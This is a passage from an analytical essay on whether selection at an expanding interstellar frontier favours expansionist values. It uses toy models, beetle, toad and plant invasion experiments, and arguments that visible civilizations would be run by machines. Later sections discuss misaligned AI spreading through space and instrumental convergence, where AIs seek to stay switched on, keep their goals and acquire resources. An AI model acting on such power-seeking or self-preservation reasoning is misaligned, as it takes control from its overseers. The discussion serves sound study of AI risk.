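Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI. Building a very capable AI would then be a strategy open only to those who want whatever such an AI happens to want. Another is that humans care about the present. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on the long-run future, and humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it, the AI spends 1 unit for every 9.9 that humans spend, and its share rises from 1% to about 9%.

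He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might win back by taxing savers. Unlike the half-spenders' handicap, it does not grow with every hop. But a one-time loss can still be large, especially if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the future.

### When copying fails

In some races, every competitor would prefer a slower pace. A utilitarian and an AI that wants to make paperclips disagree about how to use galaxies, but neither wants to waste them, so both could gain from an agreement to slow down. Locusts have no reason to join one, because they would burn a galaxy to reach the next 1% faster, and they enjoy the part that everyone else would rather avoid. The same goes for arms races if Locusts like building weapons.

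Locust values are an extreme case, but more familiar values can also prevent copying:

- An agent with moral rules may refuse to lie, steal or break promises, even when a rival gains by doing so.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which some agents want to avoid for its own sake.
- An agent may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans, while its rival has nothing comparable to lose.
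- An agent that cares about value drift has to pay to prevent it. A rival that is happy for its descendants to want anything at all can spend the money on ships.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Christiano imagines a world in which people are more easily won over to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to anything subtle.
- A careful agent may stop to ask whether its plan is a mistake, while a less reflective one simply launches.

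Most of these handicaps, such as a rule against lying or the need to keep humans alive, apply during the race and can't be put off until it is over. Christiano thinks that storing people and reviving them later would be workable instead, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. The size of the handicap depends on what a rule forbids. A ban on settling planets that already have life would be a small handicap if life is rare. A ban on using conscious workers could be a large one if consciousness turns out to be useful, and otherwise would be no handicap.

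Comparing one's own values with those of the most dangerous rival imaginable is also somewhat unfair. Some possible value systems surely have an advantage, but real rivals may have scruples and vulnerable dependants to protect too. There may also be no single ranking of values from least to most competitive, since a strategy that wins at a nearly empty frontier might do badly in a crowded interior.

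Caution can also be a weakness in bargaining. Suppose A and B play a game that at most one of them can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0. A moves first and can gamble, pass or surrender. Gambling gives the gambler a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of mutual destruction. If A passes, B has the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

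B would gamble given the chance, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from gambling, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders, even though both sides have the same options. B wins without destruction or risk because it cares less than A does about what happens if it loses. A cannot gain the same advantage without changing its values.

### Concern about suffering

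Concern about suffering may be especially hard to defer. Suppose two civilizations both value happiness and want to settle as many stars as possible, but one wants to avoid suffering and the other is indifferent to it. If careless expansion would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the first civilization faces a *disvalue penalty* of x/10, while the second faces none. The first therefore has a reason to slow down and reduce its penalty.

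The caring civilization could postpone designing happy societies, but some dangers arise during the expansion. Its probes might run simulations or control programs that suffer. Before it meets anyone else, it needs a plan for avoiding a catastrophic conflict. It also has more to fear from corrupted or hacked goals, because a small error might cause a system built to create happy minds to create miserable ones. And people who worry about suffering may doubt that colonizing space is a good idea at all, especially if they consider causing harm worse than failing to prevent it.

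Cautious people could join a less cautious project and try to reform it from inside. But if they slow the project down, its leaders have a reason to push them out, and those who stay may be the ones who do not press very hard for reform.

This is a plausible argument for some selection against concern about suffering, but it comes with no estimate of how much. Much of the cost seems to be a one-time delay for research before launch, and a simple calculation shows when that would matter. Suppose two civilizations have homes s light-years apart and send probes at nearly the speed of light, but one launches T years later. Its share of distant territory is:

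share = (1 − T/s)/2

If the two sides are 10 light-years apart, a five-year delay cuts the careful side's share from 50% to 25%, and a delay of ten years or more leaves it with nothing beyond its home. If they are 100 million light-years apart, spending a million years on reflection still leaves it with 49.5%. Civilizations probably arise more than a million years apart anyway. So needing time to reflect is a serious handicap for a faction with close rivals, but it matters little between distant civilizations.

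By contrast, if every colony has to keep using slower methods to avoid causing suffering, the loss accumulates as it did for the half-spenders. Better research before launch might remove some of that loss, for instance by finding control programs that work equally well without suffering.

Selection might also favour some humane values. The physicist David Deutsch holds that long-term growth of knowledge requires tolerance, respect for truth and openness to criticism. If he is right, a civilization without these values would eventually fail to solve the problems of expansion. Successful civilizations would not necessarily care about suffering, though, since a society can be open to criticism among its members and ruthless towards everyone else.

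### Does burning resources win territory?

Deferring spending works badly for the Eudaimonians if the race uses up the resources they were saving. In a recent online debate about strategy-stealing, one side argued that a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources could send an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed, and that spending more would barely change the arrival time. Much of the matter also lies between the starting point and the far edge, and by the time colonists have harvested it, the front may be too far ahead for it to help.

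The other side replied that competitors could spend their resources on more colony ships and armed escorts instead of speed. If a probe can usefully travel only a limited distance in one flight, perhaps ten times the average distance between galaxies, colonies in the middle would keep finding new targets within range. They might also be able to convert matter into energy quickly, using small black holes, instead of waiting for stars to burn.

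One participant illustrated this with a toy model. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn amounts a and b of what they own, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. A's payoff is:

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

B's payoff has the same form. In equilibrium, each burns 0.25, half of what it owns, and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to burn nothing and share the second galaxy equally, each would have finished with 1.

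In the same model, suppose B is a Locust that cares only about winning the second galaxy and burns its entire 0.5. A's best response is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves 71% to the Locust. A could match the Locust by burning everything, but would then have less to use for what it values.

The Locust's advantage depends on the assumption that territory is proportional to effort, and it almost disappears if extra effort matters much less. Suppose A's share is a^r/(a^r + b^r), where a and b are the efforts of A and the Locust, and a smaller r means that extra effort matters less. With r = 0.01, A burns half a percent of what it owns and still gets 48.7% of the second galaxy against a Locust that burns everything.

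The limits on speed suggest that r is small in races decided by arrival time, but battles over each system could make it much larger. One participant gave an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and estimated that unrestrained Locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value on average. A counterargument to the defenders' advantage is that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they cannot dodge. Another participant, who once thought Hanson was probably right, now gives about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the Galaxy's resources. These are personal guesses, and nobody in the debate had a detailed model of combat between stars.

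### Selection before the first launch

Civilizations may go through much selection before they launch any probes. Life based on carbon and water may arise earlier and more often than other kinds. Some planets are too small to keep an atmosphere, and others may be too large for complex animals. On a suitable planet, one species becomes dominant, then one region industrializes first, and a few states and companies pull ahead. Perhaps ten people, or ten thousand, end up with most of the influence over the first superintelligent systems, and so over what the civilization does in space.

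If each stage is close to winner-takes-all, the people who shape expanding civilizations may be much more alike than a random sample of possible minds. They would tend to be capable, ambitious and good at working in groups. Some moral values might also be common, because shared projects favour norms against free-riding, delegation favours honesty and a good reputation, and repeated dealings favour reciprocity.

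The case for this convergence includes no estimates of how strong each filter is, and it omits opposing arguments. Winning a race to build advanced AI is also weak evidence of what the winner would do with a galaxy. But if the filters are strong, civilizations would differ less in their values, so selection between them would have less effect. Concern for others might then be common when civilizations begin to expand, even if later competition works against it.

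The handicaps vary widely, and the ability to defer a cost matters more than how far a value is from expansionism:

| What a civilization values | Handicap in the race | Can it defer the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion for its own sake | None | Nothing to defer |
| Happy lives, art or knowledge once the race is over | Extra instructions, perhaps one part in a trillion of speed | Yes, if it can hold its territory and keep its goals |
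| Comfort or art at every stop | A delay at each hop, 7.5% of speed in the worked example | Only by going without in the meantime |
| The present more than the distant future | A smaller share of influence at the start | No, but the loss need not grow |
| Careful reflection before launch | A single delay, serious only if rivals are close | No |
| Avoiding suffering | Research before launch and precautions during expansion | Partly |
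| Moral limits on how to expand | Whatever the forbidden methods would have won | No |
| Protecting fragile people | Defence costs and exposure to threats | Partly, by storing people and reviving them later |
| Keeping its values unchanged | The cost of checking and correcting its colonies | No |
| Saving resources that rivals would burn | Small if extra effort gains little, large if territory goes to the biggest spender | No |

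## Experiments and records of spreading populations

Selection at an expanding edge has been measured only in living populations, such as toads, beetles and weeds spreading into empty ground. No one has observed civilizations competing for stars, but studies of these populations can show whether the process in Hanson's model happens at all and how much difference it makes.

### How a front sorts its members

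Ordinary natural selection can favour fast movers at the edge of a spreading population. Cane Toads in Oz's *Cane toad evolution*, a plain-language account by toad researchers, explains that a toad at the front has few rivals for food, so it eats more and has more offspring.

Fast movers also accumulate at the front for a simpler reason. The animals that travel farthest end up there together and breed with each other because no others are nearby. If the tendency to travel is heritable, their offspring also travel far, and the farthest travellers among those offspring breed together at the next front. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this *spatial sorting* in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, and argue that it can produce animals adept at rapid dispersal regardless of how the genes involved affect survival or fertility. Hanson's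 early leavers reach the edge by similar sorting, although his colonies don't need mates.

Theory going back to Ronald Fisher, which *Dispersal Polymorphism and the Speed of Biological Invasions* summarizes, relates the speed of a front to growth and dispersal. In the standard version, the speed is:

v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate of a sparse population, and D measures how quickly random movement scatters its members. Suppose a few animals start at one point. After time t, their numbers have grown by a factor of e^(rt), while scattering has thinned them at distance x by a factor of about e^(−x²/4Dt). The front is roughly where growth and thinning cancel. Setting rt equal to x²/4Dt gives x = 2√(rD) × t.

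D rises with the square of the distance that individuals typically cover in a given time, so doubling that distance doubles the speed of the front. The growth rate r matters less, since cutting it by 10% slows the front by only about 5%.

### Cane toads in Australia

People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to control insects in sugar-cane fields, and the toads soon became pests themselves. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the invasion sped up from about 15 km to about 60 km a year over some 80 years. If the growth rate stayed the same, the formula implies that toads at the front came to travel about four times as far in a given time.

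Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, linked the acceleration to longer legs. According to later measurements in *It is lonely at the front*, however, legs became shorter relative to body size as the toads crossed the continent, then longer again in the populations at the front. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator, but they may be poorly suited to long periods of steady travel.

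The toads' behaviour changed as well. A University of Waikato blog describes a 2014 study by Brown, Phillips and Shine, who found that the offspring of front toads moved in straighter paths than the offspring of toads from older populations, and resembled their parents in this. A toad that turns less often gets farther at the same pace, so D can rise without any change in the toads' legs. This change in behaviour is probably the toads' closest parallel to Hanson's colonists, who also differ in how they travel and when they move on.

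The evidence for inheritance is fairly good. *The accelerating anuran* reports that toads from the two regions still hop differently when raised in captivity under the same conditions. It is harder to say how much of the acceleration is due to evolution, because there was only one invasion and no comparison population that could not evolve. The model in *Spatial Assortment of Mixed Propagules Explains the Acceleration of Range Expansion* shows that, even without further evolution, a founding group with both fast and slow members can start slowly and speed up as the fast ones pull away from the rest.

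### Experiments with controls

Three laboratory experiments provided the missing comparison. In each, researchers let some populations spread normally along a row of containers and stopped others from evolving at the front.

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) used thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that mostly fertilizes itself. They sowed three seeds from each of 14 genetic lines in the first pot of each row and let the plants scatter their seeds along the row. In the control populations, they replaced each generation's seedlings with the same number of plants chosen at random from the original mix. Some rows were continuous, and others had gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

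Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, gave bean beetles a row of 144 dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. Each generation had two hours to move. In the control populations, the researchers then shuffled the beetles at random among the dishes, so fast beetles lost their place at the front, but each dish kept the same number of males and females. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used a similar shuffle on flour beetles in linked boxes of flour.

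| Experiment | Generations | Evolving and control populations | Effect of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, continuous rows | 6 | Up to 10 of each | 11% farther |
| Williams and colleagues, widest gaps | 6 | Up to 10 of each | 200% farther |
| Ochocki and Miller | 10 | 9 and 9 | 8.9% farther |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | 8 | 28 and 29 | 6% faster |

In continuous habitat, evolution increased the speed of spread by about 6–11%. The flour beetle estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 11.6%, and the plant result narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold (P = 0.060). Even in the continuous rows, the mix of plants at the front had changed substantially. Williams and colleagues conclude that large evolutionary changes can have little or no effect on the speed of spread.

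With the widest gaps, evolving populations spread three times as far as the controls. As the gaps widened from 4 to 12 seed distances, the controls slowed down, but the evolving populations did not slow significantly. Plants at the front were taller where the gaps were wider, and there was weaker evidence that they also threw their seeds farther.

They had also become better competitors. A population facing a wide gap usually has to produce many seeds before one gets across, so the plants at the front spend much of their time in a crowded pot. Hanson's oases are also separated by gaps, so the rows with gaps are a better comparison for star systems than the continuous ones. If the comparison holds, selection at a frontier in space could favour both making good use of a crowded site and leaving it quickly.

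To find out what had evolved in the beetles, both teams raised descendants of the front populations and the controls under the same conditions. In the bean beetles, dispersal had increased, but reproductive rate did not differ. Descendants of the flour beetles at the front dispersed 35% more than the controls when uncrowded, though the uncertainty on that figure just includes zero. Their growth rate was 9.9% lower. From these measurements, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues used the wave-speed formula to calculate a gain in speed of at most 13%, which is consistent with the 6% they observed. The slower growth had cancelled only part of the gain from extra dispersal.

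The beetles left behind in the core had changed too. Edge beetles dispersed 92% more than core beetles, which implies that the core beetles dispersed about 30% less than the controls. Breeding experiments suggest that low dispersal may evolve more easily than high dispersal. *Genetic architecture of dispersal behaviour in the post-harvest pest and model organism Tribolium castaneum* reports that flour beetles bred for high and low dispersal diverged greatly within two generations, mostly because the low-dispersal lines changed. The less mobile core beetles fit Hanson's 2008 picture, in which people who have given up on the race hold the interior.

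### Luck and damage at the front

Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think *gene surfing* explains the lower growth rate of the flour beetles at the edge better than a trade-off with movement does, because growth rate and movement were almost uncorrelated. In gene surfing, a few individuals found each new settlement, and whatever genes they happen to carry spread with the front, even harmful ones. In the bean beetle experiment, the leading dishes often started with only one or two beetles.

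Gene surfing may also explain why the evolving beetle populations varied so much in speed. Among the flour beetles, evolution almost doubled the variance in how far populations spread. Among the bean beetles, it made the variance in speed 41 times larger, and the two slowest of all 18 populations were evolving. Evolution speeds up the average front, but a particular front may, by chance, move more slowly than it would have without evolution.

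Evolution had the opposite effect on the plants, whose evolving populations varied less than the controls. Ochocki and Miller suggest that this is because the plants hardly mix their genes. Each line breeds almost as a clone, so the fastest line tends to take over. Machines that copy themselves would reproduce much more like these plants than like beetles, so their spread might also be fairly predictable.

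Wild populations can carry harmful mutations from a range expansion for a long time. *Allele surfing causes maladaptation in a Pacific salmon of conservation concern* finds that the salmon's burden of harmful mutations increases with distance from the southern refuge where its expansion probably began.

Faster spreading does not always go with greedier use of resources. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, found that populations expanding through small laboratory landscapes evolved more dispersal but appeared to become more "prudent" foragers at the edge. Population density was higher there than in the core, contrary to existing theory. Fronhofer and Altermatt attribute this to a trade-off between moving and foraging. A space probe might not face that trade-off, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that selection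 at an expanding front necessarily favors greedier use of resources.

### Settlers in Quebec

In *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage to be on an expanding wave front*, Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the settlement of a region northeast of Quebec City, using the genealogies of more than one million people between 1686 and 1960. Most of the present population of Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean has ancestors who lived on or close to the front of the expanding settlement.

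*Evolution during human colonizations* (2011), a research institute's release, reports that women at the front married about a year earlier than women in the core, had 15% more children, and had 20% more children who themselves married. If that 20% advantage lasted eight generations, it would multiply a family's share roughly fourfold (1.2^8 ≈ 4.3), though presumably few families stayed at the front that long.

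The explanation in the release is that good farmland was still available at the front, so people could afford to marry younger. A timid family that happened to live there could have benefited as much as an adventurous one, which makes the record weaker evidence for selection on character than it first appears. The release includes speculation that human curiosity may also have evolved during past expansions, but the study measured marriages and births, not curiosity.

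*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* also suggests that arriving early matters. Immigrants who came to Quebec after the 1750s added more family lines to the population than the first settlers did, but contributed much less to its genetic make-up. Many later arrivals failed to settle because the territory was already full.

Moreau and colleagues found that fertility was heritable at the front but not in the core. Genes may not have been responsible, since families also pass on customs. In *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion*, Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues mention social transmission of fertility as one explanation for the rapid spread of some rare gene variants in Quebec. Social transmission is probably a better model than genetics for how a colony would pass on its values, although family size is a poor measure of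 people's values.

Expansion also had harmful genetic effects at the front in humans. Peischl and colleagues sequenced the genes of 51 people whose ancestors lived mostly at the front and 51 whose ancestors lived mostly in the core. Those with front ancestry were twice as likely to carry two copies of a rare, very harmful mutation. The differences emerged within six to nine generations but had a limited effect on overall fitness.

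The anthropologist Van Arsdale, in *Better to be on the leading edge*, notes that Moreau and colleagues caution against extrapolating very far. He finds it harder to imagine the same fertility advantage among hunter-gatherers with scarcer resources. It is at least as hard to know what would take the place of farmland and early marriage among machines.

### From beetles to star systems

The toads, plants and beetles meet several of the conditions in Hanson's model. Offspring inherit some of what made their parents fast, successive generations spread along the front, and no central authority sets the pace. Researchers removed the effect of selection at the front by shuffling the beetles, but the shuffled populations still spread more than 90% as far as the evolving ones. A civilization might likewise suppress selection among its colonies without slowing its expansion much.

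The experiments lasted only six to ten generations, and the changes probably came from differences that the founders already carried. The results therefore support the idea that a filter acts repeatedly on inherited differences. They are much weaker evidence that a frontier would create motives that none of the founders had.

They do show that a filter can work quickly, since six generations were enough to triple the distance that plants spread across wide gaps. But the founding plants differed considerably from one another, and the toads could speed up fourfold, whereas probes already travelling close to the speed of light could barely go faster.

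A beetle also has no foresight, so it cannot copy a faster neighbour's strategy while saving its own goals for later, as the Eudaimonians do with the Locusts. If it spreads unusually far, it does so because of luck or inherited traits.

The other large difference is that machines might copy their goals almost perfectly. This would preserve differences between founders for thousands of generations but leave selection few new values to act on. If each colony starts from a single probe, chance could also matter a great deal. A lineage that got ahead by luck might spread its goals across a huge region even if those goals did nothing to help it expand, much as harmful genes can spread with the front of an expanding population.

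The living cases are therefore good evidence for selection on behaviour at a frontier without central control, with effects that range from modest to very large. They provide almost no evidence about selection on values, because none of these studies measured what the colonists wanted. A direct test would need colonists who have different goals but can all choose the same way of spreading, which toads and beetles cannot do.

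## Why a loud civilization would probably be artificial

There are three reasons to expect any civilization we could see from far away to be artificial. The physical argument is that a civilization, unlike toads and beetles, can send machines instead of traveling in biological bodies, and machines cope with interstellar travel better than organisms do. The timing argument is that technological civilizations spend only a small part of their history under biological control. The selection argument is that civilizations run by machines expand more often or faster, and so fill most of the settled volume.

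"Artificial" can also mean several things here: that machines do the travelling, that they make the decisions, or that they hold values their makers did not choose. Each can be true without the next. Dick (2003) gives examples in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-reproducing probes about as intelligent as humans would colonize the Galaxy, but he assumed that a biological species would control them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to have their brains scanned and to live on as software. A civilization of such people would run entirely on machines, but its values might be thoroughly human.

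### The physical argument

In Stranger Dimensions' *Seth Shostak* (2021), Shostak, an astronomer who searches for alien signals, says our fastest rockets would take 75,000 years to reach the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, which is 25 trillion miles away. He adds, "Neither humans nor Klingons are built to withstand such trips."

The 75,000-year flight time reflects the speed of today's rockets more than the limits of human biology. At a tenth of the speed of light, the flight would take about 42 years, and a crew could live through it. Biology is a much bigger obstacle on longer trips. At 99% of light speed, a ship would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Time on board would pass seven times more slowly, but the passengers would still experience about 350,000 years.

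Machines also tolerate vacuum, extreme temperatures, radiation and acceleration better than organisms do. Dick adds that a machine can pass all its knowledge to its successor, so a long series of copies need not lose any.

They can also be much lighter. Ivliev considers a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit would gather in a few hours. A crewed ship of, say, 1,000 tons would need 100,000 times as much energy to reach the same speed. Ivliev also calculates that launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If nine out of ten probes failed, the civilization could launch ten a year instead, but it would have trouble finding crews willing to accept those odds.

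The physical argument is a strong reason to expect machines to make the journey, but a much weaker reason to expect only machines at the destination, because they could carry biology with them. Ivliev's probes might bring genomes, embryos, microbes and instructions for synthetic biology, none of which needs food or company on the way. The destination could then become a planet full of living people whose ancestors arrived as frozen cells or data. The astronomer Martin Rees, in an article for Nautilus, calls interstellar travel an enterprise for post-humans, but allows that these could be organic creatures who had overcome death.

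The argument also gives some support to machine control. A probe 1,000 light-years from home would need 2,000 years to send a question and get an answer, so something on board has to make the decisions, and a frozen embryo can't. Ivliev cites a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who worried that humans might become mere passengers in space systems of their own making. But the makers could settle the main questions before launch, as the Eudaimonians do when they write their goals into their probes, so the argument gives no reason to expect the machines to have goals of their own.

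### The timing argument

Dick starts from the age of the oldest Sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the first civilizations could be 7.5 billion years old, and the first in our galaxy four or five billion. He argues that culture changes much faster than biology, so a civilization would need far less time than that to replace its biological minds. He expects a civilization to be biological for roughly the first 100 years after it develops radio and computers, then a mixture of biology and machinery, and after 1,000 years "postbiological", with artificial intelligence predominant.

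Other versions give similar dates. Gizmodo quotes Shostak as saying that a civilization with radio will have computers within 50 years, and then probably AI within another 50 to 100. In an earlier interview reported by Marketplace (2010), he allowed a few hundred years between radio and thinking machines. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, think that inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within a century or two and then persist for billions of years. If other civilizations develop as ours has, we are very unlikely to find one during the "brief sliver of time" when it is still organic.

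The argument depends mainly on how long civilizations last and how many of them hand over to machines. The exact dates hardly matter, since a biological phase of 200 or 2,000 years is tiny compared with a billion years.

Dick concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological, because he compares a biological phase of about 1,000 years with a total lifetime of a billion years. Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and others usually assumed lifetimes of about a million years, which would make one civilization in a thousand biological at any given time. A lifetime of 10,000 years, which Dick says even some pessimists accepted, would make it one in ten.

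Dick's figure also requires nearly every civilization to make the transition. If 1% stay biological permanently and last as long as the others, about 1% of existing civilizations are biological, which is 10,000 times his estimate. Hart raised the same objection to explanations of the Fermi paradox that need every alien species to behave alike.

Dick's answer is what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that smarter competitors will overtake any society that declines to improve its intelligence. He cites a 1966 book by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who thought a society could avoid domination by its intelligent machines only by keeping them much less capable than itself, and by destroying them or wiping their memories at regular intervals. The argument about competitors is plausible for rival states on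 one planet, but less so for a civilization with no rivals nearby. Dick grants that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that he is extrapolating from current trends.

One version of the timing argument does not depend on who launches the first probe. Suppose a biological civilization starts expanding at a tenth of light speed and hands control to machines 1,000 years later. By then its front has moved 100 light-years, or a thousandth of the way across the Galaxy. Because expansion takes so long, even a slow handover would come near its beginning, and nearly all the settling would happen under machine control unless distant colonies kept or restored biological rule.

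### Long-lived does not mean visible

An artificial civilization could last for billions of years unnoticed. Rees and Livio suggest that electronic minds may live "quiet, contemplative lives". Rees and Livio expect posthuman evolution not to involve natural selection, so it need not produce anything aggressive or expansionist. Their argument, like the similar one in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, does not cover machines that copy themselves and compete for stars.

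Rapid progress could also make machines hard to detect. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that any existing alien intelligences have already passed through a transition to AI, and asks how long our instruments could pick up their technology. He supposes that technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a lower level, K_min, where signals are too weak or primitive, and an upper level, K_max, where the technology is beyond our understanding. The time a civilization remains detectable is then:

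τ = ln(K_max/K_min)/α

If technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, the logarithm is about 14. A civilization whose technology doubles every 100 years is then detectable for about 2,000 years, and one whose technology doubles every five years is detectable for about 100 years. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) gives a detectable period of less than 20 years for the fastest-improving artificial civilizations, those with α of 1 per year or more.

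Searches for signals would therefore tend to find slow developers. Suppose half of all civilizations double their technology every 100 years and the other half have an α of 1 per year. If both kinds arise at a steady rate, more than 99% of those detectable at any moment would be slow. So even if almost all civilizations are artificial, the first signal we detect would not necessarily come from a machine.

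Garrett makes an exception for megastructures, which may outlast their builders and must give off waste heat whatever technology they use. Such structures would make a civilization loud, so his model is much less of a problem for detecting loud civilizations than for detecting radio transmissions. But this means a long artificial phase is not enough to make a civilization visible, and we also need a reason to think machines would build on that scale.

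### The selection argument

The selection argument holds even if most machine-run civilizations never expand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 out of 100 civilizations stay under biological control, and each has a 1% chance of expanding. The other 40 pass to machines, and each has a 10% chance. On average, 0.6 biological civilizations and 4 machine-run ones would expand, so machines would run 4/4.6, or about 87%, of the expanding civilizations.

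Now suppose that the machine-run civilizations also expand twice as fast. If all the civilizations start at about the same time and have room to keep expanding, doubling the speed multiplies the volume by eight, because volume grows with the cube of speed. The machine-run share of the settled volume is then 32/32.6, or about 98%.

The ratio of machine-run volume to biological volume has three factors:

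(40/60) × (10%/1%) × 2³ ≈ 53

The timing argument bears on 40/60, the ratio of civilizations that hand over to those that do not. The other two factors say how much more often, and how much faster, machine-run civilizations expand. Changing them makes a large difference:

| Chance of expanding, biological | Chance of expanding, machine-run | Speed of machine-run fronts | Machine-run share of expanders | Machine-run share of volume |
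|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Double | 87% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | Equal | 87% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | Double | 40% | 84% |
| 5% | 5% | Equal | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 1% | Double | 6% | 35% |

If machine and biological civilizations are equally likely to expand and do so at the same speed, machines run 40% of the settled volume. That equals their share of civilizations at the start, so selection has not raised it. If machines are ten times less likely to expand, perhaps because they prefer contemplation, biological civilizations hold most of the volume even when their fronts move half as fast.

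The assumption that the machines' fronts would move twice as fast is also doubtful. A civilization can keep biological rulers and still send probes, as Tipler imagined. Its fronts would then move about as fast as those of a machine-run civilization, and the machine-run share would drop from 98% to 87%. The speed of light also limits the advantage. If biological civilizations can expand at 90% of light speed, even a front moving at light speed would cover only 37% more volume.

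The tenfold difference in the chance of expanding has a similar weakness. If machine-run civilizations expand more often only because probes are cheap and hardy, biological rulers could use the same probes, and the machine-run share would fall towards 40%. The argument shows that machines would be *in charge* only if handing decisions over to them itself makes expansion more likely or faster.

An artificial civilization might be louder because its members could live much longer. Dick quotes Sagan and the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, who thought that radio conversations between stars would be unsatisfying for beings who live for decades, but much more interesting for very long-lived ones. A long life would presumably help with expansion too, since an immortal machine could launch a probe and still be around for the results 10,000 years later. But it would still need a reason to want those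 results.

### Whose values the machines would carry

None of this shows that the machines would have values their makers did not choose. An aligned AI could make all the important decisions in a civilization and carry out its makers' wishes in every galaxy it reached.

In the original example, suppose 30 of the 40 machine-run civilizations have aligned AI and 10 have misaligned AI. If both kinds have a 10% chance of expanding, then on average 3 aligned, 1 misaligned and 0.6 biological civilizations expand. Machines still run 87% of the expanders, but only 22% of all expanders have misaligned AI.

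The result is different if the aligned AI inherits its makers' reluctance to leave home. Suppose it expands with the same 1% chance as the biological civilizations, while misaligned AI keeps its 10% chance. There are then 0.3 aligned expanders, 1 misaligned and 0.6 biological, so machines run 68% of the expanders and misaligned AI runs 53%. A fairly small group can end up with most of the territory, but only because the example assumes that misaligned AI is ten times as eager to go. The three arguments support the three claims to very different degrees:

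| Argument | Machines do the travelling | Machines make the decisions | Machines hold values their makers did not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Strong support, especially for long flights | Some support, because orders from home take too long | No support |
| Timing | Indirect support, since artificial minds need no living bodies | Strong support if nearly all civilizations hand over | Little support, since AI or uploaded people could keep the old values |
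| Selection | Support where probes make expansion cheaper or faster | Support only if handing over makes expansion likelier or faster | Support only if unchosen values do the same |

### The lack of any known case

All three arguments generalize from one planet whose history is unfinished. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, makes this step explicit by using the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place in the universe is not special. He argues that if AI on Earth eventually becomes a single superintelligence that spreads through the Galaxy, we should expect the same elsewhere. This conclusion depends heavily on the condition about Earth, which is a forecast, since nobody has seen an AI take over a civilization. The forecasts by Dick, Shostak and Rees also draw on the same few decades of computing, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if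 each had independent evidence.

Rees and Livio acknowledge that conjectures about advanced life are much shakier than those about simple life. Earth's record does support the claim about travel. Every craft that has gone to another planet has been an uncrewed machine, sent because people wanted it to go.

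## Whether aligned or misaligned AI would want to expand

An AI that makes a civilization's main decisions would have to choose whether to send probes to other stars. Researchers developed most of the theory on this choice to find out whether AI would take power from humans. Some of that theory applies quite well to space expansion, though other parts are hardly relevant.

### Why different goals can lead to the same plans

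*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both do better if they stay switched on, keep their present goals, learn more, become more capable and acquire resources. The idea is most useful when nobody knows an AI's final goals, and Bostrom thought we could infer little about them from high intelligence alone (the *orthogonality thesis*).

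A star is a very large resource, so it is tempting to conclude that nearly every capable AI would want as many as it could get. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that this kind of reasoning can run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

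An agent with several goals may forgo something useful if getting it would damage something else it values. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

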